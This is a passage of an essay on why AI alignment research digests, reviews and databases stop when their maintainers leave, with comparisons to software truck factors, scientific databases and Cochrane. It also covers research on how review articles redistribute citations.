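| Akash's reading list | October 2022 | February 2023 | 1 | Nobody known | Not given | Stampy agreed, but apparently didn't take it over |
| Longterm Wiki | 2025 | May 2026 | 1 | QURI | Probably a new job and lack of money | None |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | 2020 | Still running | 5 in 2024 | BlueDot Impact | – | BlueDot staff, after Ngo |
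| AISafety.info (Stampy) | By 2023 | March 2026 | Small crew and volunteers | Grants and donations | – | – |
| AISafety.com | By 2025 | Still in use, 2026 | 1 maintainer and volunteers | Owner at first; now asks for donations | – | – |
| Shallow Review | November 2023 | December 2025 | Small team | Nobody in 2023; Coefficient Giving in 2025 | – | – |
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | February 2026 | 34 writers, 14 staff | UK government and Mila provide staff | – | New lead writers in 2025 |
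| MIT AI Risk Repository | August 2024 | December 2025 | 8, shared with other projects | Coefficient Giving | – | – |
| Alignment Journal | 2026 | 2026 | 2 managing editors, 8 senior editors | Two funds, for the first year | – | – |

All five of the stopped projects had one or two regular workers, and nobody took any of them over, though at least one person meant to. A reader who replied to the announcement in *Larks's Shortform* had "informally committed" to continuing the annual review and asked when the next one would normally be due, but no 2022 edition seems to have appeared. Akash's handover to Stampy also apparently got no further than a friendly reply, so an offer of help isn't much evidence that a project has a successor.

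A small project can last, of course, as AISafety.com has with Robertson as its main maintainer.

The comparison also favors the larger teams, because most of their projects are young. The Shallow Review and the International AI Safety Report are about three years old and the MIT repository is a little over two, so none of them has yet run as long as Shah's newsletter, which lasted four years and three months. At the end of 2020, the newsletter was coming out most weeks, Larks had finished a fifth annual review, and Riedel and Deibel had just released their database. All three projects would have looked healthy in a table like this one, but two years later nobody was maintaining any of them.

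Better evidence comes from projects that have already lost someone important. BlueDot's course continued after Ngo and Jones left, the International AI Safety Report came out under new lead writers, and the MIT team still has most of the people who collected its data. All three had paid staff, who could treat the departures as vacancies to fill, but there was no such vacancy when Shah stopped.

Paid projects depend instead on alignment's few funders. Coefficient Giving paid for both the 2025 Shallow Review and the MIT repository. If it stopped funding synthesis, the field could lose its main index of research and its main database of risks in the same year, even if everyone who worked on them wanted to continue.

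### Half a full-time job

Shah's figures make it possible to work out what replacing the Alignment Newsletter would have cost. At the 15 to 20 hours an issue that he gave in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, 50 issues a year would take:

- 50 × 15 hours = 750 hours
- 50 × 20 hours = 1,000 hours

A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so the newsletter took 42% to 56% of a full-time job. Shah published slightly fewer than 50 issues a year. In the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, he was puzzled to have reached only issue 145 instead of 157, because he had forgotten that the newsletter was fortnightly in summer 2019. If all 173 issues took as long as those in the first year, the whole run took 2,600 to 3,500 hours, or about one and a half to two years of full-time work.

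Half a full-time job is very little for a field that had about 400 full-time workers in 2022. If a full-time editor had cost $150,000 a year, including overheads, the newsletter would have cost $75,000, a quarter of what the Alignment Journal would pay reviewers for 100 papers. Money was probably not the main obstacle, although someone would have had to notice that the work needed funding.

Half a job is also far too much work for most volunteers, as Shah's recruits and Larks found in different ways, but too little for a career. An organization could combine it with something else, such as a literature database or an annual review. Shah had the spreadsheet as well as the newsletter, but he had no employer responsible for keeping them going.

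The hours for the other projects are harder to add up. The Shallow Review's team spent 140 hours on its entries, but that figure leaves out much of the work, and Larks never seems to have published one. So it's impossible to say how many people the field would need to keep all its digests, reviews and lists current, though a handful of full-time staff could probably cover the kinds of work Shah, Larks, Riedel and Deibel used to do.

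### How many researchers used the newsletter?

Even when a project depends completely on one person, the field may not depend much on that project. In 2022, alignment researcher Daniel Filan asked people how useful they had found various alignment resources. His survey got 99 usable responses, 30 from people with paid jobs in technical alignment research.

Filan reported both the total usefulness of a resource and its average usefulness to the people who had used it. The average is the total divided by the number of users, so one can work backward:

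number of users = total usefulness ÷ average usefulness

Dividing a resource's total points by its average gives the number of people who used it, so a total of 18 and an average of 3 would mean six users. For the Alignment Newsletter, this implies that at most six of the 30 paid researchers had used it. Those who had used it rated it highly.

This is surprising, because Shah wrote in 2019 that nearly everyone in the field was reading the newsletter. He may have been right then, but the field grew quickly afterward, and someone who got their first research job in early 2022 would have seen hardly any new issues. Some respondents may also have read an occasional issue without counting it as a resource they had used.

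Thirty volunteers are also a weak basis for a conclusion about the whole field. Even in a random sample, six users out of 30 would be consistent with a true share of about 8% to 39%. Filan's sample wasn't random, and people who answer surveys about alignment resources probably use more of them than their colleagues do. Shah had advertised a survey on this subject in issue 172, and if it was Filan's, the newsletter's readers were especially likely to take part. Both effects should have raised the newsletter's numbers.

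By 2022 the newsletter was most likely very useful to a minority of professional researchers. Its 2,600 subscribers included many people outside that group, and students and newcomers may have lost more when it ended. But they had courses and reading lists, and BlueDot was spending far more on those than anyone had spent on the newsletter.

### Truck factors

Programmers have a blunt measure of how much a project depends on a few people, called the truck factor. It is the number of people who would have to quit, or be hit by a truck, before the project was in serious trouble. Programmers worried about this before they had a name for it. In 1994, a user of the programming language Python sent its mailing list a made-up announcement that its creator, Guido van Rossum, had died. The user had just come from a meeting where the main objection to Python was that it depended on van Rossum.

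Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculated truck factors for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. First they estimated who knew each file well enough to maintain it, by giving every developer a score for that file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × C − 0.321 × ln(1 + O)

F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, C is the number of changes the developer made to it, and O is the number of changes other people made. A developer counted as an author of a file if their score was at least 3.293 and above 75% of the highest score for that file. Avelino and colleagues then removed the developer who was an author of the most files, then the next, and so on, until fewer than half of the files had an author left. The truck factor was the number of developers they had removed.

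The truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would stall a project, was one for 45 of the projects Avelino and colleagues studied (34%) and two for another 42 (31%). The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had the highest truck factor, at 57. The sample came from the most popular projects on GitHub, and the researchers had already excluded those with the fewest developers, so ordinary projects probably do worse.

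This calculation doesn't work for a newsletter, but the rule is easy to adapt by counting how many people would have to leave before more than half the work had nobody to do it. That number is one for the Alignment Newsletter, since Shah wrote most of it, and also one for Larks's reviews and the Longterm Wiki. It is at most two for the TAI database. By this standard, the alignment projects that stopped were no more precarious than about two-thirds of the popular software in the sample.

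A long list of contributors can make a project seem less dependent on a few people than it is. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included its thousands of user-submitted installation recipes, but only two when they left the recipes out. Shah's nine possible contributors were somewhat like the recipe writers, because they could add entries to the newsletter but didn't run it. The same is true of the 50 researchers who looked over the 2025 Shallow Review and many of the International AI Safety Report's 100 experts. But counting who wrote which pages wouldn't show Bengio's own importance to the Report.

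A low truck factor doesn't always lead to serious trouble. Avelino and colleagues asked developers whether their project would be in trouble without its main authors, and got clear answers for 57 projects. Developers of 30 projects agreed at least partly that it would. Developers of the other 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought someone else could take over.

Three of the projects had in fact lost their only main author:

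- In dropwizard/metrics, problems went unfixed for a long time after the author left, until another developer offered to maintain it.
- Homebrew-cask came through well. A developer gave the credit to thorough documentation and to colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules.
- PocketHub, an app whose one main author had worked at GitHub, was almost inactive. Three people were working on it in their spare time.

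Software is easier to hand over because a new maintainer can run the program to see whether a change has broken it, and users will complain if it stops working. Someone who took over the Alignment Newsletter would have had no such test of whether they had chosen the right papers.

Developers most often named documentation as the best protection against losing a main author. It came up in 36 answers, while only five mentioned funding or paid developers. This supports the MIT team's written procedures and the schedule Robertson published for AISafety.com. Documentation would have helped less with Shah's later issues, which relied so much on his own opinions.

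### Databases in biology and palaeontology

Biologists have been putting databases online since the early 1990s, long enough to see many of them disappear. Attwood and colleagues (2015) followed 326 public databases over 18 years. More than 60% disappeared, and another 14% survived only as archives that nobody updated. Most of the remaining databases, about a quarter of the total, were important to their host institution's main work and had its core support.

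Many biological databases begin as part of a student's degree, with no plan for maintaining them, according to *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources*. Some become "zombie databases", which stay online without maintenance after the creator loses interest, runs out of money or changes jobs, and can gradually become misleading. The TAI database fits this description fairly well, except that Gooen's app shows the date of the data on every page of results.

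In *25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases* (2018), Imker tested a larger group, the 1,727 databases that the journal *Nucleic Acids Research* had described in its special issues since 1991. Among databases introduced from 2001 onward, availability fell by about 3.8% for each additional year of age. Of those introduced between 1991 and 2001, on average 39.5% still worked. The journal was selective, and it encouraged upkeep with an unusual penalty. Its editors could refuse to publish new database papers by the senior scientist responsible for a neglected database. Alignment has no equivalent penalty, and it's hard to see who could impose one on volunteers.

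The figures for palaeontology are much worse. *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases* (Dowding, Dunne and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of 118 databases run by researchers without support from a government body became inactive within five years, the length of many large research grants. The paper's longer-term figures conflict. According to the abstract, about 85% of databases last less than 15 years, but according to the main text, fewer than 15% survive for ten years and 5% for more than 15. By either set of figures, a four-year newsletter and a six-year series of reviews had fairly ordinary lifespans.

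Some palaeontology databases have lasted more than 20 years with only one or two dedicated volunteers and free or cheap hosting. One of them, the Neptune Sandbox database of marine microfossils, had funding in only 16 of the years since 1990, and a single expert maintained it. A cyberattack on the Berlin museum that hosted it cut off public access. The museum lacked adequate safeguards, partly because there was no dedicated technical support. Copies that other people had stored elsewhere are helping with the recovery. An enthusiastic maintainer can keep a database running after several grants have ended, but it still needs money for security and someone to take over when the maintainer retires.

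Other long-lived databases have merged. Neotoma, which holds records of past plants and animals, is absorbing 34 smaller databases so that their curators can share software and hosting and still look after their own data. An alignment version might combine Stampy's answers, the Shallow Review's references and the MIT team's list of risks. This would save some technical work, but it wouldn't reduce the number of people who have to read papers.

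The SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics is an example of stable support. It spends close to 11 million Swiss francs a year on its databases and software, which pays for about 75 full-time posts, according to *Managing the life cycle of a portfolio of open data resources* (Gabella, Duvaud and Durinx, 2021). The Swiss government provides over half of the money. SIB's scientists maintain more than 160 resources, but the institute gives special funding only to a selected group, which it reviews regularly. Resources that are no longer relevant can be archived.

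An American funding program similarly gives a scientific database three years to start up, up to ten years of main support in competitive stages, and three years to wind down. Shah's rolling three-month commitment had the same purpose on a smaller scale, but nobody paid him to wind the work down. A grant that included a few weeks' pay for closing a project would at least give the maintainer a reason to write a final notice, hand over the files and say which parts were out of date.

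### Medical reviews and Cochrane's lost funding

A missing update matters more when the evidence changes quickly. Shojania and colleagues measured how quickly it changes in medicine in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007). A systematic review tries to find and assess every study on a question by a stated method. They took 100 good ones from 1995 to 2005, each of which pooled the results of clinical trials of a drug, device or procedure, and looked for later evidence that would justify an update. Such evidence included a result becoming, or ceasing to be, statistically significant, a change of at least half in the size of an effect, and new information about harm.

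Half of the reviews lasted at least 5.5 years without a signal that they needed updating, but 23% had one within two years of publication, and 7% had one by the day they came out. Reviews on heart disease and related subjects went out of date faster. Shojania and colleagues judged the signals without specialists in each subject, so they may have missed some changes and overrated others.

Counting from the end of the search for studies, only 11% of the medical reviews had a signal within two years that they needed updating. Most of them could therefore have gone without an update for as long as alignment went without an annual review, with little lost. Alignment reviews can't be left that long. Leech thought that the active lines of research had changed completely within five years, and Bengio's team published an update after nine months because their first edition was already behind. It would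 be astonishing if alignment reviews lasted a median of 5.5 years before needing an update, though no one can apply Shojania and colleagues' method to most of the alignment literature, because it has few repeated trials with results to pool.

Medicine also has Cochrane, an international network that prepares and updates systematic reviews. It was the obvious example of an institution that didn't depend on particular people. In August 2021, the British government's health research agency told Cochrane's UK review groups that it would stop funding them at the end of March 2023, as Cochrane explained to its authors. When the funding ended, 19 of the 52 groups that produced Cochrane's reviews closed, according to a *Nature* report that a member of an online forum quoted in *News from Cochrane*.

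The separate center that supported Cochrane's work in Britain also lost its funding and closed a year later, and its blog, Evidently Cochrane, closed too. The blog was a digest of health evidence that had published almost 700 posts in more than 11 years, according to its farewell post. It had the backing of a large organization and lasted nearly three times as long as the Alignment Newsletter.

An institution can protect reviews against the loss of a person and still leave them exposed to the loss of a funder. Cochrane had about 19 months' notice of its funding cut, during which it consulted its members, set up a central editorial service and asked authors to keep sending in proposals and updates. AI Safety Support ran out of money while waiting to hear about a grant. If Coefficient Giving stopped paying for synthesis, long notice would help somewhat, but alignment has no central body that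 could reorganize the work.

### Fragility or healthy replacement?

The same endings may mean that the field keeps losing useful work, or that people drop old projects and start better ones. Biologists disagree about this too. Michael Galperin helped to run the best-known list of molecular biology databases. According to an undated post by the DCC, a British center for digital curation, he thought that databases with useful content usually survive, even if they have to find another funder or host. Imker's results partly support him. Among databases introduced before 2013, 80% of the most-cited quarter still worked, compared with 44% of the least-cited. But a fifth of the most-cited ones had gone, or had moved somewhere Imker couldn't find.

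*Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions* covers a narrower group, databases about where molecules attach to proteins. Of the 79 it identified, 26 had become completely unavailable. Some were redundant because another database held the same information. In many cases, though, the information was lost, and someone would have to spend time and money to recreate it.

If alignment projects ended because something better had replaced them, the replacement should have come first, or at least soon after. Mostly it didn't:

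- **The newsletter.** The ML Safety Updates began three months after Shah's last issue, which is a short gap. It reported new research, but no one seems to have resumed his combination of long explanations and an outsider's opinion. The Alignment Journal's reviewer abstracts may eventually do some of this, four years later and only for papers that the journal publishes.
- **The annual reviews.** Nearly two years passed between Larks's last edition and the first Shallow Review, and research from 2022 mostly fell in between. One entry in the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, on experiments with frontier models, lists ten sets of results from 2023 and one from 2022. Nobody has resumed the comparison of charities.
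- **The TAI database.** The former trader's collection, which Claude read and labeled, is the nearest thing to a successor. It came about five years after the last data in the original, and at first it left out forum posts, which Riedel and Deibel had partly covered.
- **The Longterm Wiki.** Nobody seems to have replaced or restarted it in the six months since active maintenance ended.

The annual review is the best example of healthy replacement. One of Larks's readers wrote that they had never cared about where to donate, and had used the reviews to catch up on research they had missed and to give beginners a dozen papers to start with. The Shallow Review serves that reader at least as well as Larks's reviews did, but donors lost out in the change.

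In alignment, a project's survival has depended less on how useful people found it than on whether its maker still had time for it. None of the makers who stopped said that readers had lost interest or that a competitor had done the job better, though Larks thought that large donors had made the review less useful. One newsletter stopped even though readers rated it 4.47 out of 5, which would be unlikely if the field were replacing weaker projects with stronger ones. Plant scientists once had the same complaint about their genome databases. Individual researchers had started most of them, and the databases' survival depended on those researchers' continuing enthusiasm, as The Scientist's *Save Our Data* describes.

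Shah may well have done more good by spending those 15 hours a week at DeepMind than on the newsletter, which few paid researchers in Filan's survey seem to have used by then. The problem is that he was the only person who could decide, and when he stopped, nobody else had to consider whether the work was worth half a salary.

The losses were limited. Shah's 173 issues and Larks's reviews are still available, as are the papers they describe. A researcher who missed something in 2022 could often find it later through citations or colleagues, and can now ask a language model. But nobody can recover the judgment of a well-informed reader at the time, such as what Larks would have thought of the organizations that were relying on FTX when it collapsed.

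### The projects nobody remembers

The table is seriously biased because it includes only projects that somebody still remembers or links to. A newsletter that lasted six issues in 2019, or a spreadsheet its maker abandoned after a month, would be very unlikely to appear in it.

Biology shows how large this bias can be. The editors of the molecular biology list remove defunct databases every year, so anyone who browses it sees mainly the survivors. Galperin's optimism rested partly on the list's numbers, which implied that only 98 of 1,176 databases, or 8%, had ever dropped off it. But a 2008 study of database addresses in journals found that almost 40% no longer worked reliably. The two figures cover different groups, and a dead address doesn't always mean a dead database, but a gap that wide suggests counting removals from a list is a poor way to measure losses.

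Forgotten alignment projects probably had short lives, so including them would lower the average lifespan and make upkeep look even harder. They could also support the kinder explanation that there were already enough reading lists, if nobody noticed when one disappeared. Checking this would require knowing whether anyone was using the list, and for most projects that information was never public or has disappeared too.

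Imker avoided much of the problem by starting from old journal articles and checking what had become of every database in them. Someone could do the same for alignment in a week or two by searching LessWrong and the EA Forum for announcements of newsletters, databases and reading lists from 2015 to 2022 and recording when each one was last updated.

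## What review articles do to a field, and whether alignment shows the same

When a newsletter or an annual review stops, readers lose a way of finding research. Whether the field loses anything more depends on how reviews affect the research they cover. McMahan and McFarland found that in the established sciences, most papers get fewer citations after a prestigious review covers them, while a few get more and become the standard works in their area. Nobody seems to have run the same test on alignment research. Alignment's newsletters and reading lists may instead increase citations to the papers they cover, because researchers seldom cite a newsletter or reading list in place of a paper.

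### Fewer citations for most papers

McMahan and McFarland used data on 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. They counted an article as a review only if it appeared in an Annual Reviews journal, which gave them 6,495 reviews. These reviews cited about 509,000 of the articles, or fewer than one in ten. The definition leaves out many reviews, but they accepted this because the omissions should make the effect of reviews look weaker than it is.

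They then built a statistical model of how many citations an article receives each year. Citations usually rise for about five years and then decline, so the model gives each article its own curve. It also adjusts for the journal's standing, the subject, the lengths of the article and its reference list, and how often researchers cite the article alongside works that reviewers chose. They used the model to test whether an article's citations depart from its expected curve after a review cites it, excluding citations from the reviews themselves.

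After a review first cited it, the average article could expect about 11% fewer citations in each later year. But for the median article that reviews had cited, the fall was nearly 40%. The model predicted that around 30% of reviewed articles would gain citations, and that only about one in eight of these would more than double their citations.

Suppose an article would have kept getting 10 citations a year. The median effect multiplies this by 0.617, so after one review it would get about 6 a year, or 62 over a decade instead of 100. With the 11% figure, it would get about 9 a year.

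The two figures differ because they describe different groups. The 11% is for an average article in the whole sample. Most articles in the sample were never cited by a review, so they give no information about a review's effect, and including them probably pulled the estimate toward zero. The 40% is for the middle article among those that reviews did cite. A simpler model that didn't estimate a separate effect for each article gave a fall of about 33%. The larger figure is therefore the better guide to what happens to reviewed papers, but it is a median. Times Higher Education's *Literature reviews ‘poach attention’ from original research* reported it as an average.

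The paper seems to have a slip of its own in what it says about repeated reviews. According to McMahan and McFarland, an article can expect about 30% fewer citations after its third review. But they measured reviews on a logarithmic scale, which implies this formula:

citations after n reviews = citations without reviews × m^log₂(1 + n)

Here m is the effect of the first review, about 0.89 for the average article. Three reviews give log₂(4) = 2, and 0.89² is about 0.79, so the fall should be 21%. A 30% fall would take seven reviews. This affects only the minority of articles that more than one review cited, and the main results don't depend on it.

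### From separate clusters to a few hubs

McMahan and McFarland also looked at co-citation. Two papers are co-cited when a later paper cites both, which suggests that its author saw a connection between them. For each review, they drew a network of the works it cited and compared the links from the seven years before the review with those from the seven years after.

Before a review, the typical network had several tight clusters with few links between them. Afterward, the clusters were looser and more of the links ran through a few hubs. Clancy's *Literature reviews and innovation* gives the example of a 1997 review of models that combine climate science with economics and politics. Before the review, the network had clusters on regional policy, uncertainty and climate modeling, and one paper with few citations had links to two of them. Afterward, that paper was the hub of the whole network.

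To check whether this pattern was general, McMahan and McFarland measured the number of steps from one paper to another and how often two papers co-cited with the same third paper were also co-cited with each other. Both measures fell more after a review than after an ordinary article, by 0.145 and 0.208 standard deviations respectively.

Editors may commission reviews at a particular stage in an area's growth. To make the comparison fairer, McMahan and McFarland matched about 6,500 reviews with other articles whose reference lists had looked similar beforehand. The difference in steps was still 0.109, but the difference in clustering dropped to 0.070, about a third of the first estimate. Much of the loosening would apparently have happened without the reviews.

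Works were most likely to become hubs if researchers already co-cited them often and they linked different clusters. Even a work near the top on both counts gained only a little over a tenth of a standard deviation in centrality. Reviewers' own papers did no better than the self-citations in the matched articles, so there was no sign that reviewers used their position to promote themselves.

### Spotlight, black box or exemplars

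These results bear on three accounts of what a reviewer does:

| Account | What the reviewer does | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Points readers to the important papers | Most of the papers gain citations |
| Black box | Packages settled results so that others can use them without looking inside | The papers lose citations more or less equally |
| Exemplars | Chooses a few works to represent the area | Most papers lose, a few gain, and the links rearrange around those few |

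The third account fits best. Most reviewed papers lost citations but nearly a third gained them, so reviews don't act only as spotlights or only as black boxes. Some black-boxing presumably happens too, since researchers often cite the review instead of the papers it describes.

Fewer citations aren't necessarily a loss to science. If ten papers establish the same result, later authors save everyone time by citing the clearest one. The other nine teams get less credit, which matters a good deal to junior researchers, but readers still learn the result. It's worse when one of the other nine papers contained something that didn't fit the reviewer's account. McMahan and McFarland think such work can disappear from the discussion entirely.

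### Would it have happened anyway?

A review might record a change that was already under way. Clancy compares this to newspapers, which report great events without causing them. Matching only partly solves this problem, because experts may see differences between two areas that don't appear in citation data. The ideal experiment would be to commission many reviews and publish a random half.

As a check, McMahan and McFarland repeated the network analysis without the later papers that had cited the review, and the results hardly changed. They concluded that reviews influence even researchers who don't cite them. That's possible, but the results would look the same if the area had been reorganizing regardless of the review.

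An earlier study, *The kiss of death?* (Lachance, Poirier and Larivière, 2014), found no effect. It tracked biomedical papers from 1990 that reviews first cited in 1992 or 1995, measuring the share of each paper's lifetime citations that came in each year. That share didn't change significantly after the review, however often the paper was cited. A comparison with clinical research gave no meaningful sign of an effect either. The study wasn't limited to Annual Reviews, so both studies could be right if only the most authoritative reviews redirect citations. But the disagreement is a good reason not to treat the 40% as a general rule.

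Nobody seems to have repeated McMahan and McFarland's test on newer data. *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (2025) compares citations to reviews and to ordinary papers from 2000 to 2024. The median citation score was 0.44 for ordinary papers, 0.66 for narrative reviews and 0.90 for systematic reviews. The higher scores for reviews are consistent with reviews taking citations from other papers, but the comparison doesn't track what happened to the papers those reviews covered.

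The best causal evidence comes from Wikipedia and suggests the opposite. Clancy describes an experiment in which Thompson and Hanley had graduate students write 98 Wikipedia articles on chemistry and econometrics, then published a random half. Papers cited in the published articles later received 91% more citations in academic journals than papers cited in the unpublished ones.

The likely explanation is that researchers read Wikipedia but are embarrassed to cite it, so they cite the papers they find there. With an Annual Reviews article, they can cite the review itself. If that's right, a summary's effect on the papers it covers depends a lot on whether people consider the summary respectable enough to cite.

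### Coherence helps, rigidity doesn't

Reviews could also affect how well a field works. Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2022), in *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge*, mapped the concepts in about 583,000 physics abstracts and 2 million social science abstracts, linking two concepts whenever they appeared in the same abstract. In each subfield they looked for cores, densely connected groups of central concepts.

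Papers in subfields with fewer cores were more innovative on average. The researchers counted a paper as innovative if later work cited it without also citing the older work it built on. In physics, where they could measure agreement, papers in subfields with fewer cores also contained more words expressing it. They suggest that a field needs some common foundation before anyone can overturn it.

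But papers were also more innovative where the concepts in the core changed more from year to year, and in most fields this yearly turnover fell, by between 16% and 33% over the periods studied. These are correlations, and an innovative idea in this sense isn't necessarily correct. Still, they suggest that a shared picture of a field is most useful when people keep revising it.

Kang (2024), in *The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences*, measured whether the attention to each of 28,504 biomedical subfields came from distant researchers and topics or mostly from nearby ones. Subfields that drew mostly nearby attention were more likely to suffer a sudden collapse in citations later. Total citations could hide how narrow the attention was, because a small group of collaborators can make a subject look popular by citing one another.

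Kang also looked at the clinical trials in 1,962 Cochrane reviews. Researchers who were close in the collaboration network tended to get similar results, and distant ones were more likely to challenge a significant finding. Combining many trials therefore won't always settle a dispute, since some of the agreement may come from shared habits.

Both findings are relevant to alignment, where many researchers know each other and publish on the same websites. A digest that brings in outsiders' work and takes alignment work to outsiders probably does more good than one that circulates the group's own papers among its members.

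### How divided alignment research is

Few people have studied the structure of alignment research, and most of them didn't look at who cites whom. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected 707 preprints and 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and grouped them by text similarity. They found five clusters, with theoretical work mainly on the Forum and applied work mainly among the preprints. They also thought that the field's preference for fast publication had made it hard for young researchers to enter.

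This looks a little like the typical network before a review, with several active groups and no obvious center. But papers can use similar words without citing each other, so the clusters aren't directly comparable with McMahan and McFarland's. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, did use citations. It searched a map of science for groups of papers that contained a substantial amount of safety work. This is a good way to find where safety research is, but it doesn't show whether a review changed anything.

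Alignment itself is also split. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) describes two groups with limited communication, one working on how models behave and the other on the representations inside them.

The evidence on the divide between AI safety and AI ethics is more detailed. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, measured the divide using co-authorship. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths between the two groups.

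The figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so it is weak evidence that the connection between the two camps is especially fragile. A few prolific authors would connect almost any two groups in this network. Removing the 400 best-connected of 4,564 authors raised the share of collaborations within one camp from 83.1% to 90.7%, a real increase but a less dramatic one than the paper's wording suggests. The split itself is well supported, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

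People can read each other's work without writing papers together, so co-authorship probably exaggerates the separation between safety and ethics researchers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers on how seriously each dealt with the other field's ideas, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. About 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never mentioned the other field.

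Most of these papers had no reason to mention it. Someone testing a defense against adversarial attacks doesn't need to discuss fairness in hiring. The scores are also rather uncertain. The researchers' own ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their answers.

Their sample also shows how a review can affect later research without anyone intending it. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added papers from 35 labs and researchers identified in earlier surveys, apparently including the 2024 Shallow Review. A lab that the Shallow Review missed was therefore less likely to appear in a study of the whole field two years later.

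### Competing ways to divide the field

Researchers disagree about how to divide up alignment. *AI Alignment* has chapters on learning from feedback, learning when conditions change, assurance and governance. CSET used robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which it said weren't exhaustive. In 2025 a postdoc at CHAI proposed seven main groups, plus an eighth for fairness and other topics less associated with safety, and a commenter replied that they had done something similar the year before. In the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, Leech put each piece of work in one cluster and admitted that even a list of links is "plenty subjective".

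Unlearning is a good example of the confusion. Arb Research listed it as a separate agenda in the 2025 Shallow Review, while the postdoc grouped it with interpretability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list it in one place among methods that only safety researchers use, and later among privacy methods that both fields work on. A funder asking how much of the field works on interpretability would get a different answer depending on the classification scheme.

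The choice of central works varies too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) treats four papers as canonical, each with over 1,000 citations. All four are about training AI systems on human preferences or feedback. They suit a study of how researchers think about human values, but a newcomer who took them as the canon for all of alignment would miss interpretability and agent foundations.

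If alignment developed hubs as McMahan and McFarland describe, papers on human values would be strong candidates. Hubs tend to link separate groups, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics meet most directly over which values AI should follow. Moral reasoning came up in 31% of the papers that seriously tried to connect the two fields and 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the connecting papers dealt with robustness against attacks, so a review built around the links between the fields could easily leave out a large body of technical work.

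### What could apply to newsletters and forum posts

Alignment digests could single out some papers as exemplars, as review articles do. Anyone who covers 10 papers out of 100 is telling readers which ones matter, as Shah did when he chose articles based on his own view of alignment. A newsletter can affect which papers readers know even if they never cite it.

Newsletters, reading lists and courses probably wouldn't cause the same fall in citations. Researchers treat them more like Wikipedia than like Annual Reviews, so being listed in one should bring a paper extra citations if it has any effect. But a newsletter can reduce the number of people who read the paper itself. Few people who opened Shah's emails clicked through to the papers, so a paper could gain citations from people who had read only Shah's summary.

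Academic surveys are different because researchers can cite them. To support the statement that alignment has several subfields, a researcher can cite *AI Alignment* instead of a paper from each subfield. Alignment papers also cite forum posts, but a researcher submitting to a journal may prefer a more formal source.

The size of the effect shouldn't carry over even to surveys. McMahan and McFarland estimated it from articles with at least 10 years of citations, and much of alignment research is younger than that. Papers that mostly cited journal articles also lost more citations than others, while alignment researchers cite many preprints and posts. And a paper about a 2022 model would lose citations quickly with or without a review.

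The change in network structure may depend even more on prestige. Many of the articles that McMahan and McFarland matched with Annual Reviews articles were reviews from other journals, so their result partly measures the extra authority of Annual Reviews. Alignment has no publication with that standing. Several reviews of the field have come out since 2016, but researchers still divide it up in many different ways, as one would expect if no reviewer had enough authority to settle the matter.

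### How to test it

An ordinary citation database would miss too much alignment research. *Unintentional AI safety research* mentions a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents said the Alignment Forum was their main place for sharing research. A proper test would need dated links between forum posts as well as dated citations between papers. The academic literature does have plenty of citations to study. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that the average safety article has 33, about twice the average for AI research, although ETO defines safety broadly.

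Three comparisons look practical:

- **The end of the Alignment Newsletter.** Shah stopped because he was busy and tired, which had nothing to do with the quality of that summer's papers. Someone could compare papers he summarized in his last active year with similar ones from the year after. The weakness is that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and changed which papers people cited.
- **A major survey.** A researcher could map how often others cited the references in *AI Alignment* together before and after it came out, and compare them with similar papers it left out. The seven-year periods that McMahan and McFarland used would be too long, but two years might be enough.
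- **A random choice.** The Shallow Review's editors could pick 200 borderline papers for the next edition, include a random half, and add the rest a year later.

The last would give the clearest answer. If each group had 100 papers and the logarithms of their citation counts had a standard deviation of about 1, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a fall of a third or a rise of a half in citations. It could probably detect effects as large as those found for Annual Reviews or Wikipedia, but not a change of 10%. The editors would have to accept a slightly less complete list for a year.

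In the first two comparisons, researchers would also have to account for other things that attract citations. Kang found that machine-learning papers received about 20% more monthly citations after their authors put code online than similar papers without code. If Shah preferred papers with code, his newsletter could look more influential than it was.

### One shared map or several

A shared overview of the field would have clear benefits. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that separate groups end up rediscovering each other's concepts, and a reviewer who reads both groups' work can prevent some of this. A summary of many studies can also improve decisions. Clancy describes an experiment with 55 people, mostly policymakers, at an event about programs that inform voters. The studies used in the experiment had all found no detectable effect on voting. People who heard the combined results gave these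 programs 10–20% less of an imaginary budget than people who heard about one study. They were only slightly better at predicting the result of another study, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

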